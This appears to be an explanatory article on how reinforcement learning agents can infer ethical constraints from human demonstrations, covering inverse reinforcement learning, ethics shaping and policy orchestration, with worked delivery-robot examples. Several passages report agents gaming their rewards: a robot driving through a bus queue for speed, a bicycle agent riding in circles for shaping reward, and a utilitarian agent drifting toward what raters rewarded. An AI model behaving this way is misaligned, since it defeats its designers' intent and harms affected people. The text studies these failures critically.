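# Learning Ethical Constraints from Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning

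## What is an ethical constraint, and how can an agent infer one from behaviour?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its behaviour towards actions that lead to more reward. An ethical constraint limits how the agent may pursue that reward. It comes from a norm, a standard of conduct that people follow or expect others to follow, which may be moral, legal or a matter of manners. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from recorded behaviour and looks for the reward that would best explain it, so it may help recover norms that nobody has written down.

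Suppose a delivery robot is rewarded only for speed. It loses a point for every minute between the shop and the customer's door, and the fastest route runs through a bus queue. People jump aside when the robot drives at them, so the queue doesn't slow it down, and it will learn to take that route. The robot hasn't malfunctioned, because its reward doesn't account for the people in the queue. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) calls this "specification gaming", where a system reaches its goal in ways that the affected community finds unacceptable.

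For a long time, most researchers tried to write the missing norms into the program by hand. *Learning Machine Morality* (2023) points out that such rules are hard to define precisely and can contradict each other, especially in complex social settings. For example, a robot can't obey "do not obstruct people" until the rule specifies a distance and a duration. "Stay off the road" and "give way to wheelchairs" conflict when the pavement is so narrow that the robot can only give way by rolling off the kerb. Adding more rules does not solve the problem, because robots will still meet cases that the rules' writers did not think of. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), present-day autonomous machines, including delivery robots, meet combinations of tasks and constraints that nobody can specify exhaustively in advance.

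People who walk down that pavement every day handle most of these cases without consulting a list. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore assume an agent that can observe how members of a society behave but cannot access the laws, business guidelines, social norms and moral values behind the behaviour. The agent must infer these from examples.

### States, rewards and policies

The standard model of the learning problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $S$ (where the robot is, where the people are), a set of actions $A$ (move left, wait), and a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. It also has a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, here a number from 0 up to but not including 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the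 agent got there. The agent's aim is to maximise its return, the discounted sum of all future rewards:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward two steps away counts for 0.81 of its face value.

A policy, written $\pi$, specifies which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of taking each action. Many algorithms find a good policy by estimating Q-values. $Q(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible from then on. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate toward a target, which is the reward plus the discounted Q-value of the best action in the new state. Suppose the estimate is 5, the reward is −1, the best action in the new state has a Q-value of 10, and the discount factor is 0.9. The target is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, which is 3 above the estimate. With a learning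 rate of 0.1, the estimate rises by a tenth of that gap, to 5.3. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest Q-value but occasionally tries a random one, and the algorithm repeats the update until the Q-values barely change.

The robot's Q-value for driving at the queue ends up higher than its Q-value for going round it, solely because driving at the queue saves time. Further training will not change this order.

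### Linear IRL

IRL keeps the states, actions, transitions and discount factor but removes the reward function. The learner instead has $m$ demonstrations, each a recorded trajectory of states and actions from someone whose conduct serves as a model.

The space of possible reward functions is too large to search, so researchers usually start by assuming that reward is a weighted sum of a few measurable features: $R_w = w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + \dots$ The designer chooses the features $\phi$, and the algorithm finds the weights $w$. For the robot, $\phi_1$ might be minutes saved and $\phi_2$ the number of people forced to step aside.

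Next come the feature expectations of a policy, the discounted amount of each feature that it accumulates on average:

$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\phi(s_0,a_0,s_1)+\gamma\,\phi(s_1,a_1,s_2)+\gamma^{2}\phi(s_2,a_2,s_3)+\cdots\big]$$

The demonstrators' policy is unknown, so we estimate its feature expectations from the recordings by summing the discounted features along each trajectory and averaging over the $m$ trajectories. If a courier forces one person aside at the first step and another two steps later, the discounted sum for the second feature on that trajectory is 1 + 0.81 = 1.81.

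Since reward is a weighted sum of features, the expected return of a policy is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore have the same expected return, whatever the weights. So a learner that matches the demonstrators' feature expectations does as well as they do by their own standard, even if it never finds their true weights. This guarantee holds only if the demonstrators cared about the chosen features and no others.

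The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights. It solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem to find the best policy for the resulting reward, then estimates that policy's feature expectations. It compares these with the demonstrators', adjusts the weights to shrink the gap, and repeats until the two agree closely enough. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, the version that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004 outputs a set of candidate weight vectors, and the designer picks one after inspecting the policies they produce.

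An example with invented numbers shows how this works and where it fails, ignoring discounting. Ten human couriers walk from the shop to the door and can take any of three routes.

| Route | Minutes saved | People forced aside | Couriers who take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the queue | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Round the queue | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| The long way | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The couriers save 1.0 minute and force 0.3 people aside on average. If the weights start at 1 for minutes saved and 0 for people forced aside, the best policy drives through the queue and forces 3 people aside. This is far above 0.3, so the weight on people has to fall. Once it drops below −1/3, the best policy switches to going round the queue, and the number forced aside jumps from 3 to 0 without passing through 0.3.

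If all ten couriers had gone round the queue, we would have the opposite problem, because many different rewards would explain their behaviour. A weight of −0.4 per person would fit, and so would −400. The agent could not tell from the data whether the couriers were avoiding a small discourtesy or an atrocity, and this matters as soon as it meets a situation they never faced. A reward of zero everywhere would also fit, because every policy would then earn nothing and so every policy would be optimal. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem "inherently ill-posed" for this reason. In the mixed case of the table, the all-zero reward is the only one that fits, because the couriers' choices are optimal only if all three routes are equally good, and no other pair of weights makes them so.

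### Maximum entropy IRL

Real people are not perfectly consistent, and a method that assumes they are will either fail to fit them or fit them with nothing. Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed a way out in 2008, and much of the later work on inferring norms builds on it. Maximum entropy IRL looks for a probability distribution over whole trajectories. The distribution must reproduce the demonstrators' average feature counts and must otherwise be as random as possible, so that it adds no assumption the data do not support. The result is a simple formula:

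$$P(\xi\mid w)=\frac{e^{\,w\cdot\phi(\xi)}}{Z(w)}$$

Here $\xi$ is a trajectory, $\phi(\xi)$ its total feature counts, and $Z(w)$ the sum of the numerator over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A trajectory's probability is thus proportional to the exponential of its reward. Good routes are likely, slightly worse ones slightly less likely, and terrible ones rare. (In this form the formula suits a world where each action has a certain outcome. Where chance plays a part, the transition probabilities enter too.)

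The algorithm then picks the weights under which the recorded trajectories are most probable. For one demonstration the logarithm of the probability is $w\cdot\phi(\xi)-\log Z(w)$, and the gradient says how this changes as the weights change. The first part contributes $\phi(\xi)$, the counts in the demonstration. The second part contributes the derivative of $\log Z(w)$, which is

$$\frac{1}{Z(w)}\sum_{\xi'}\phi(\xi')\,e^{\,w\cdot\phi(\xi')}=\sum_{\xi'}P(\xi'\mid w)\,\phi(\xi')$$

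The right-hand side is the expected feature count, the average over all trajectories according to their probability under the current weights. The gradient is therefore the demonstrated counts minus the expected counts. If the couriers force fewer people aside than expected under the current weights, the weight on forcing people aside goes down. When the gradient reaches zero, the two sets of counts are equal, which is the matching condition of linear IRL.

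Suppose an update for the couriers starts with weights (1, 0), which give the three routes rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Dividing the exponentials of these rewards (7.39, 2.72 and 1) by their sum, 11.11, gives the routes probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model's expected values are then 1.58 minutes saved and 2.00 people forced aside, while the couriers' averages are 1.0 and 0.3. The gradient is (1.0 − 1.58, 0.3 − 2.00), or about (−0.58, −1.70), and with a step size of 0.5 the new weights are about (0.71, −0.85).

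Under those weights the probability of going through the queue falls from 0.67 to 0.10, and the expected number of people forced aside is 0.29, which almost matches the couriers' average after a single update. The update overcorrected the first feature. The model now expects 0.80 minutes saved, while the couriers save 1.0, so the next update raises the weight on speed again. If the updates continue, the weights settle at about 2.08 and −1.39, and the model reproduces the couriers' split of one, eight and one across the three routes. The all-zero reward no longer fits the behaviour, because it would make the three routes equally likely, and eight couriers in ten went round.

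Maximum entropy leaves some ambiguity. If the people in the queue always stood on a flower bed, the recordings would not show whether the couriers were avoiding the people or the flowers.

### Reward terms, soft constraints and hard constraints

The learned weight of −1.39 represents a norm as a reward term. This term is added to the one for speed, so the two trade off at a fixed rate: forcing one person aside lowers the reward as much as taking 40 seconds longer. A robot that maximises this reward goes round a queue of three. If the queue thins to one person, going through gives a reward of 4.16 − 1.39 = 2.77, against 2.08 for going round, so the robot drives at that person. Whether this is a defect depends on the norm, and it may be about right for a norm against brushing past someone.

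A soft constraint also permits some violations. Its simplest form is a penalty inside the reward, so it overlaps with the reward term, but designers can instead count violations separately and cap them. They might let the robot maximise speed as long as it forces aside no more than one person per ten deliveries on average. The robot facing a queue of one person could then cut through on one trip in ten. The designers specify only this limit, not an exchange rate between minutes and people.

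With a hard constraint, the designers mark the queue as a set of forbidden states, and no saving of time can justify entering it. Shah and colleagues write this into the maximum entropy formula by multiplying the exponential by an indicator, which is 1 for a trajectory that avoids every forbidden state and 0 for any other. Without the indicator, a finite penalty always leaves the bad route some probability, because an exponential is never zero. If none of the ten couriers had gone through the queue, the updates above would have kept lowering the weight on people without end, since no finite weight can rule that route out completely. Maximum likelihood constraint inference handles such cases directly, by testing whether forbidding a state makes the demonstrations more probable.

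Shah and colleagues give another reason to separate constraints from rewards. A single reward function that matches an expert's behaviour can become too complex, and brittle under small changes, whereas a simple reward plus a few clear prohibitions may explain the same behaviour more easily. For example, drivers differ in how much they value a short trip or pleasant scenery, but they all stay within the lane boundaries.

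Philosophers draw a similar distinction, which *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) describes as one between evaluative categories, such as good and bad, and deontic ones, such as right and wrong. Unlike right and wrong, good and bad come in degrees, allow a neutral middle, and depend on what the alternatives were. A reward term is structured like an evaluative category and a hard constraint like a deontic one, so designers who choose between them are partly deciding what sort of norm they are teaching. An allowance of one person per ten deliveries fits neither category well, because it counts violations as if each were wrong but permits a quota of them.

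### IRL among the approaches to machine ethics

Machine ethics is the study of how machines can behave ethically. Its methods are either top-down, starting from an ethical theory or a set of rules, or bottom-up, learning from data. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is bottom-up, as is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an agent using people's ratings or comparisons of its outputs.

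*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024), a systematic review of papers published before 4 January 2024, provides the best count of the work that uses reinforcement learning. Its search of seven databases returned 605 hits. The number of papers left after filtering is unclear, because the introduction gives 62 and the caption of the selection diagram gives 48. The review lists 14 papers under regular reinforcement learning, 13 under multi-objective methods (which pursue several rewards at once), 7 under IRL and its variants, 3 under constrained or safe reinforcement learning, 2 under models in which the agent sees only part of the state, and 5 under other algorithms. A couple of papers appear under two headings.

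On those figures IRL is a minority method, although the reviewers write that most researchers adopted either multi-objective methods or IRL. The count of 7 IRL papers is probably a little low, because a 2019 journal version of Noothigattu and colleagues' work, which learns its constraints by IRL, is listed only under multi-objective methods. The review also sorts papers by the part of the learning system they change. 22 papers change the reward function and 8 change the policy, so most of the field treats ethics as something to add to the reward.

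Later surveys have not repeated this count, but they suggest that inferring constraints has become a subject of its own. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is devoted entirely to methods that infer implicit constraints from demonstrations. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues) covers the wider field, where learning from behaviour is one technique among many. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) criticises both rule-based and reward-based approaches and argues for agents built around virtues.

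The reviewed experiments are mostly small, and some have little to do with ethics. Vishwanath and colleagues note that systems designed to learn human norms often look more like systems that learn preferences, such as a robot chef that learns which meals its owner likes. Few teams share a test environment, and most compare their agent with one that has no ethical component, which is an easy baseline to beat. The reviewers also found that most papers did not say whose ethics the agent was supposed to learn, and only three named an expert or demonstrator as the source.

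## How can ordinary human behaviour be used to correct an agent's reward?

The couriers were doing the robot's own job, so their trips could show how people weigh speed against courtesy. Such recordings are expensive to collect. Recording whoever happens to be on the pavement is much cheaper, and hardly any of the people walking a dog or going to work push through a bus queue either. Wu and Lin (2018; preprint 2017) use this kind of behaviour in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their method, ethics shaping, estimates how people usually act in each state and adds a penalty or a bonus to the agent's reward where its policy departs from that estimate. The designer still writes a reward for the task but doesn't have to list the norms.

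The method assumes that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever people are trying to achieve. In Wu and Lin's example, the designers of a supermarket robot would write a reward for fetching items and paying at the till. The robot would learn the rest, such as helping a lost child or reporting a wet floor, from recordings of people shopping or wandering about a commercial district.

The people in the recordings need to have different goals, because whatever they still do alike is a fair candidate for a norm. If everyone is heading for the station, they all turn left at the corner, and turning left looks like a norm. If some are heading for the park and others for the school, some turn left and others right, but nearly all of them still walk round the queue. Wu and Lin therefore limit the method to norms that do not depend on the agent's task, such as helping injured people or not hitting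 animals while driving.

### From action counts to a human policy

The human data are a list of state–action pairs. For each state, Wu and Lin count how often people took each action, then turn the counts into probabilities with a formula that they borrow from Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*:

$$\pi_H(a\mid s)\;\propto\;C^{\Delta_{s,a}}\,(1-C)^{\sum_{j\neq a}\Delta_{s,j}}$$

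Griffith and colleagues designed it for a teacher who watches an agent and labels its actions "right" or "wrong". $\Delta_{s,a}$ is the number of "right" labels for action $a$ in state $s$ minus the number of "wrong" ones, and $C$ is the probability that a label agrees with the best action. Wu and Lin have no labels, so they count every recorded action as a "right" label. They then shift the counts in each state to average zero, which imitates a mixture of praise and criticism.

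The formula's value for one action divided by its value for another is $C/(1-C)$ raised to the difference between the two actions' counts, so shifting all the counts by the same amount changes nothing. Wu and Lin set $C$ to 0.95 in all their experiments, which makes $C/(1-C)$ equal to 19, so each extra observation of an action multiplies the odds in its favour by 19.

Suppose the delivery robot can drive through the queue or go round it, and the recordings show one more person going round than going through. The odds in favour of going round are then 19 to 1, so the human policy gives going round a probability of 0.95 and going through a probability of 0.05.

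The agent's policy must also take the form of probabilities before anyone can compare the two. Wu and Lin compute them from the agent's Q-values with the Boltzmann distribution:

$$\pi_Q(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/k}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')/k}}$$

The temperature $k$ determines how strongly differences in Q-values affect the probability of each action. In the couriers' table, going through saves 2 minutes and going round saves 1. If these are the robot's Q-values and $k$ is 0.455, the robot goes through with probability 0.9 and goes round with probability 0.1.

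### The penalty and the bonus

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when they are identical and grows as the first puts more weight on outcomes that the second makes unlikely:

$$D(s)=\sum_a \pi_Q(a\mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi_Q(a\mid s)}{\pi_H(a\mid s)}$$

At the queue this is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.05) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.95), which is 2.601 − 0.225, or about 2.38. Wu and Lin turn it into a shaping reward, which they add to the task reward:

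$$H(s,a)=\begin{cases}-c_n\,D(s) & \text{if } \pi_Q(a\mid s)>\pi_H(a\mid s)\ \text{and}\ \pi_H(a\mid s)<\tau_n\\[2pt] \;\;\,c_p\,D(s) & \text{if } \pi_Q(a\mid s)<\pi_H(a\mid s)\ \text{and}\ \pi_H(a\mid s)>\tau_p\\[2pt] \;\;\,0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The agent receives the penalty for an action that it favours more than people do and that people almost never take, such as cutting into a line. It receives the bonus for an action that it favours less than people do and that people nearly always take, such as stopping for someone who is badly hurt. The threshold $\tau_n$ should be close to zero and $\tau_p$ high, so that ordinary differences in taste fall between them and do not change the reward. The designer can use the scale factors $c_n$ and $c_p$ to weight avoiding wrongs and doing good separately.

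With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9 and both scale factors at 1, the robot's two options come out as follows.

| Action | Agent's probability | Human probability | Task reward | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive through the queue | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2 | −2.38 | −0.38 |
| Go round | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1 | +2.38 | 3.38 |

Driving through was better by 1 and is now worse by 3.75. The penalty and the bonus are equal in size because the divergence is a property of the whole state, not of either action. In a state with more options, every action that qualifies for a penalty therefore gets the same one, whether it is slightly odd or seriously harmful.

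### Ethics shaping and IRL

Wu and Lin's ethics shaping estimates what people do, measures how far the agent's behaviour is from that, and uses the distance as a reward. No step infers a reward function, so Noothigattu and colleagues were wrong to write in 2018 that the system obeys guidelines "learned from demonstrations using IRL".

They also discuss IRL by name and want to avoid it, mainly because recording many people who are all pursuing the agent's goal is expensive. If a designer records only a few people to save money, the agent will pick up those people's habits. People may also be poor at the task, and an agent that learns from them will be too. They have a further complaint about norms that depend on what happened earlier. In their list of contributions, they describe ethics shaping as much cheaper than IRL.

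*Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2019) does not repeat the description. However, it is an extended abstract that has no related work section and does not cite Wu and Lin, so the omission does not show that the claim was withdrawn. The longer article it summarises, in the *IBM Journal of Research & Development*, may or may not repeat the description. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) correctly describes the final reward as the sum of a task reward and an ethical reward, which measures the difference between the agent's behaviour and that of an average human.

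The mistake matters because the two approaches fail in different situations. An IRL learner that has put a negative weight on forcing people aside can apply that weight on a street nobody recorded, provided it can measure the feature there. Wu and Lin acknowledge this strength of IRL, but their own formula gives every action the same probability in a state without recordings. With two actions, each gets a probability of 0.5, which crosses neither threshold, so the agent receives no penalty whatever it does. Their data are easier to collect, but they have to cover the situations in which the norm matters.

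### Three experiments with simulated people

Wu and Lin tested ethics shaping in three small simulated worlds. In each, they compared SARSA, a standard learning algorithm, with and without the shaping reward. SARSA updates Q-values much as described earlier, except that its target uses the action the agent takes next instead of the best one available.

No human being supplied any data. The authors generated the "human" trajectories themselves, mostly as random walks that obey ethical rules.

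*Grab a Milk* takes place on a 10 by 10 grid. A robot starts in one corner and must reach a carton of milk in the opposite corner. It loses a point for each step and gains 20 for the milk. There are 16 babies in the room, five of them crying. The robot comforts a crying baby by entering its cell but hurts a quiet one by doing the same, and the task reward doesn't account for either effect. The simulated people avoid quiet babies, and comfort crying ones in neighbouring cells, with probability 0.95.

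With shaping, the robot learned to cross fewer quiet babies and comfort more crying ones, and learning took about as long as before. It comforted more babies than the simulated people did, because they reacted only to a baby in the next cell. The robot could plan a route past several crying babies, since rewards feed back through the Q-values to earlier steps. This is an advantage over copying people's actions one state at a time.

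The task was an easy test, though. The shortest route has 18 steps, nine in each of two directions, and there are 48,620 ways to order them. With so many equally fast routes, the robot could avoid disturbing the quiet babies with little or no delay.

In *Driving and Avoiding*, the ethical norm can conflict with the task. A car moves faster than the traffic around it and can steer left, steer right or go straight. It loses 20 for a collision and gains 0.5 for going straight. Injured cats lie in some lanes, but the reward has no term for hitting them. The cats stand for vulnerable people, such as the victims of an accident. The car can see only a limited distance ahead, so it sometimes has to choose between hitting a cat and hitting another car. The simulated drivers give priority to avoiding the cats. Over 150 runs, the shaped agent hit far fewer cats, with no significant difference in collisions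 or total reward.

In *Driving and Rescuing*, elderly people with dementia are stranded in the traffic, and the car rescues them by driving through their positions. This is harder than avoiding cats, which the car can do in several ways, because there is only one way to reach a person. The shaped agent rescued significantly more people than the unshaped one and had about as many collisions. It earned slightly less reward, which Wu and Lin attribute to the extra lane changes.

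They also claim that shaping makes exploration safer, because the penalties arrive during training and reduce the total number of unethical acts. An agent still has to commit an act before it receives the penalty, so shaping can't prevent all unethical acts during training.

These experiments are good evidence that ethics shaping can carry a norm from a set of recordings into an agent's behaviour. They are no evidence that real recordings contain the norm, because it was written into the data and the simulated people were made to obey it nearly all the time. IRL was not run on any of the three tasks, so the claim of lower cost rests on an argument about data collection, not a measurement.

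### Rare acts and common wrongs

How often people do something is weak evidence of whether it is wrong. Pedestrians rarely walk into loading bays, but a delivery robot may need to enter one several times a day. The robot will be more likely than people to enter, and people's probability of entering will be below the threshold, so the method will penalise the robot for making its deliveries.

The borrowed formula can make a harmless choice look like a violation, even when the data include people with a variety of goals. Suppose six of ten people pass a lamp post on the left and four pass it on the right. At $C$ = 0.95, the difference of two observations gives odds of 361 to 1, so the probabilities are 0.997 for the left and 0.003 for the right. Passing on the right then looks like a violation, although the observed shares of 0.6 and 0.4 seem safely between the thresholds.

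The reason is that the formula was designed to estimate the probability that an action is the teacher's single best choice, not the share of people who take it. Griffith and colleagues assume that the teacher has exactly one best action in mind for each state. Where several actions were equally good in their own test games, they took 10 points off all but one to keep the assumption true. In *Grab a Milk*, by contrast, most cells have two equally fast moves towards the milk.

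More data make this worse. Suppose 100 people pass the lamp post, choosing sides at random. A split of 55 to 45 would be unremarkable, yet it gives odds of 19 to the tenth power, about six trillion to one. The penalty grows with these odds. For an agent that takes the less popular side nine times in ten, the divergence is 2.38 when the counts differ by one, 4.98 when they differ by two, and about 26 when they differ by ten. The penalty therefore depends on how many recordings exist for a state, not on how bad the action is. Plain frequencies would fix this, since 55 and 45 in a hundred would remain 0.55 and 0.45, but they would not help the robot in the loading bay.

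Wu and Lin do not discuss rare but harmless acts directly. They come closest when they require that the data come from people with diverse objectives, which they say minimizes biases unrelated to ethics. With plain frequencies, this requirement would be a reasonable answer for everyday choices such as the lamp post.

Wrongs that most people commit are a deeper difficulty, because they make the premise false. If 95 in 100 drivers exceed the speed limit on a stretch of road, an agent that speeds there receives no penalty. An agent that keeps to the limit meets the condition for the bonus, because people nearly always speed and it seldom does. The shaping reward therefore pushes it to break the law.

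Wu and Lin come close to addressing this problem when they discuss an objection to IRL from Thomas Arnold and colleagues, who warned in 2017 that a learner may inherit unethical biases from its data. They answer that ethics shaping only needs people who are ethical, while IRL needs people who are also skilled at the task. This does widen the choice of people to record, but the rest of their answer, that most people obey a universal ethical code, only repeats their original premise.

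Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, argue that observing what people value cannot by itself establish what is right, and propose that machine ethics combine observation with ethical principles. On this view, a recording of 95 speeding drivers is useful information about the road, but someone still has to supply a principle for deciding whether to copy them.

*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) reports on autonomous vehicles trained to follow classical ethical theories using human feedback rather than recorded behaviour. The utilitarian agent was meant to choose the outcome with the greatest total benefit, but it drifted from that aim because the human raters rewarded what looked heroic. After a certain point in training, the learned reward levelled off while the true utility kept falling. The paper concludes that the model had learned human ethics "as humans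 practice it, not as philosophers define it". Whether this was a failure depends on whether one trusts the utilitarian measure or the raters. Either way, the policy absorbed the raters' leanings, and there is no obvious way to stop this from happening with recorded behaviour.

A designer could look for common wrongs in the data and remove them. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* notes that the norms exist only in the dataset, so a regulator who wanted to know what to expect of the agent would have to read through it, which would be tedious at any realistic size. It also criticises the approach for ignoring changing morals. This is a little unfair, as Wu and Lin suggest keeping a queue of recent counts for each state, so that a penalty disappears once people abandon the norm behind it, though they did not test the idea. Some newer systems use no recordings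 and instead derive the shaping reward from a large language model's judgements under several ethical theories.

### When shaping changes the best policy

Reward shaping is older than ethics shaping and is normally meant to speed up learning without changing the policy that is eventually learned. A delivery robot that earns a reward only at the customer's door may wander for a long time before it learns anything, so designers add small rewards along the way.

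Extra rewards can easily spoil that policy. Klassen's lecture slides (2016) describe an agent that was supposed to ride a bicycle to a goal but rode in circles instead. If an agent is rewarded for every metre it rides towards the goal and loses nothing for riding away, it gains reward on every lap. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) warns more generally that arbitrary changes to a reward may lead the agent to exploit the change at the expense of the original task.

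Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such faults to the form of the added reward and found a form that is safe. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and the agent receives

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Suppose state A has potential 0, state B has potential 10, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Moving from A to B pays 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Moving back costs 10, which discounting reduces to 9 because it happens one step later. The lap earns nothing.

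The same cancellation happens on any path. When we add up the discounted shaping rewards, the potential of each state appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and only the starting state's is left over:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0)$$

This holds for bounded potentials and endless trajectories. Every policy that starts in $s_0$ gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, adding any other kind of reward may make the learned policy suboptimal for the original task.

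Ethics shaping does not have the safe form, which is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. Its reward depends on the action and on the agent's current policy, and at the bus queue it changed which policy was optimal. This change was intended, because driving through the queue is optimal under the task reward, and an agent whose optimal policy was preserved would still learn to do it.

For this reason, the existing remedies for shaping do not help here. A 2015 method converts an arbitrary reward into a potential-based one, but *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that later work found this conversion can alter the optimal policy. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), it protects only the first action of a trajectory. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) offers a simpler remedy, to reduce the shaping reward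 gradually to zero during training. That suits advice about how to find the door, but if a designer faded out ethics shaping in the same way, the robot would end its training with only the task reward and would again go through the queue.

By giving up the guarantee, the designer loses any assurance about side effects. In *Grab a Milk*, the state records only the robot's position, not which babies it has already comforted. Each step loses one point, so with a fixed bonus of more than 2 points for stepping towards a crying baby, the robot could keep gaining reward by stepping back and forth forever, much as the bicycle did by circling.

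The bonus in ethics shaping changes as the agent learns, which probably helps. As the agent comes to favour the action, its policy approaches the human policy, so the divergence and the bonus both shrink. Wu and Lin intend this because no correction is necessary where the two policies agree.

Because the correction fades, it can become too weak to change the robot's preference. In the queue example, the penalty and the bonus together initially shift the comparison by 4.75 in favour of going round. By the time the agent is equally likely to choose either option, the divergence has dropped to 0.83 and the combined shift to 1.66. If driving through saves one minute, as in the table, that shift is still large enough. Learning settles with the two options valued at about 1.42 and 1.58, and the robot slightly prefers going round. If driving through saves three minutes, the correction becomes too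 weak before the robot's preference changes, and it keeps driving through the queue.

The designer can raise the scale factors but can't tell from the human data how far to raise them. A value that works for a saving of one minute may be too low for a saving of three, and a very high value magnifies every mistaken penalty for harmless behaviour. Wu and Lin tried a range of scale factors in each of their worlds and reported the best results.

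## How does an agent choose between a task policy and an ethical policy?

In ethics shaping, the designer adds a correction to the task reward and trains a single policy on the sum. In policy orchestration, Noothigattu and colleagues instead train a task policy on the environment's own reward and a separate constraint policy on a reward inferred from norm-abiding demonstrations. An orchestrator then picks which of the two policies the agent follows at every step. The delivery robot might follow its task policy along an empty pavement and switch to its constraint policy when a bus queue comes into view.

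The idea is part of a wider programme at IBM Research. In *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, Rossi and Mattei (2018) propose that an agent should be free to choose how to reach a goal, within limits set by ethical principles.

### Training the two policies

Learning the constraint policy, $\pi_C$, takes two steps. Linear IRL finds feature weights that explain the demonstrations, and reinforcement learning then finds a good policy for the inferred reward. The task policy, $\pi_R$, needs only reinforcement learning on the environment's reward. Both policies are complete before the orchestrator starts to learn.

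Noothigattu and colleagues give several reasons not to use the constraint policy alone, as a cautious designer might, even though it reflects something of both the task and the norm that the demonstrators obeyed while doing it. Like Wu and Lin, they point out that demonstrators may be poor at the task. Recording demonstrations may also be too dangerous or expensive in some places, so the agent has to learn by itself how to act there. They also hope that an agent with both policies will combine them in ways no demonstrator thought of, and so get more reward than the demonstrators did without breaking the norm.

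The designer could also combine the task and the norm earlier. One option is to add the inferred reward to the task reward and train a single policy on the sum. Another is to record the task policy's behavior, mix those recordings with the demonstrators', and run IRL on the mixture. Noothigattu and colleagues wait until the policy stage so that an observer can see which policy chose each action, though this doesn't settle whether the agent is transparent. They did not run the alternatives for comparison.

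### Contextual bandits and Thompson sampling

The orchestrator is a contextual bandit algorithm, named after the "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines, called arms, with unknown payouts. The gambler learns about a machine only by playing it, so trying an uncertain machine means giving up a play on the best one so far. In the contextual version, the gambler sees some facts, the context vector $c$, before each choice. The usual assumption is that the expected reward of arm $k$ is a weighted sum of these facts, $\mu_k\cdot c$, with weights that the algorithm must learn.

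Thompson sampling settles how often to try the doubtful machines. For each arm the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the unknown weights. At each turn it draws one random sample $\tilde\mu_k$ from each distribution, plays the arm for which $\tilde\mu_k\cdot c$ is highest, and updates the distribution for that arm with the reward it receives. In the version that the orchestrator adapts, the distributions are normal (bell-shaped):

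$$\tilde\mu_k\sim\mathcal N\big(\hat\mu_k,\;v^2B_k^{-1}\big),\qquad B_k=I+\sum c\,c^{\top},\qquad \hat\mu_k=B_k^{-1}\sum c\,r$$

The sums run over the times the algorithm played arm $k$, and $r$ is the reward it received each time. $I$ is the identity matrix, and $v$ sets how widely the samples spread.

Suppose a robot can enter an office block by the lift or the ramp, and the context is the constant 1. $B_k$ is then 1 plus the number of times the robot has used that entrance. After 99 trips by lift with a total reward of 50, the estimate for the lift is 50/100 = 0.5. After three trips by ramp with a total reward of 1.6, the estimate for the ramp is 1.6/4 = 0.4. If $v$ is 1, the standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.5, so the sample for the ramp is higher than the sample for the lift about 42% of the time. The robot therefore keeps trying the ramp, because three trips are too few to estimate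 its reward precisely. If the estimates were still 0.5 and 0.4 after 9,999 trips by each entrance, both standard deviations would be 0.01 and the robot would almost never take the ramp.

Researchers judge such algorithms by their regret, the reward lost by not always playing the best arm. *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2012) proved that with high probability the total regret after $T$ choices grows no faster than $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of facts in the context. A hundred times as many choices raise the bound only about tenfold, so the average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that expected reward is linear in the context.

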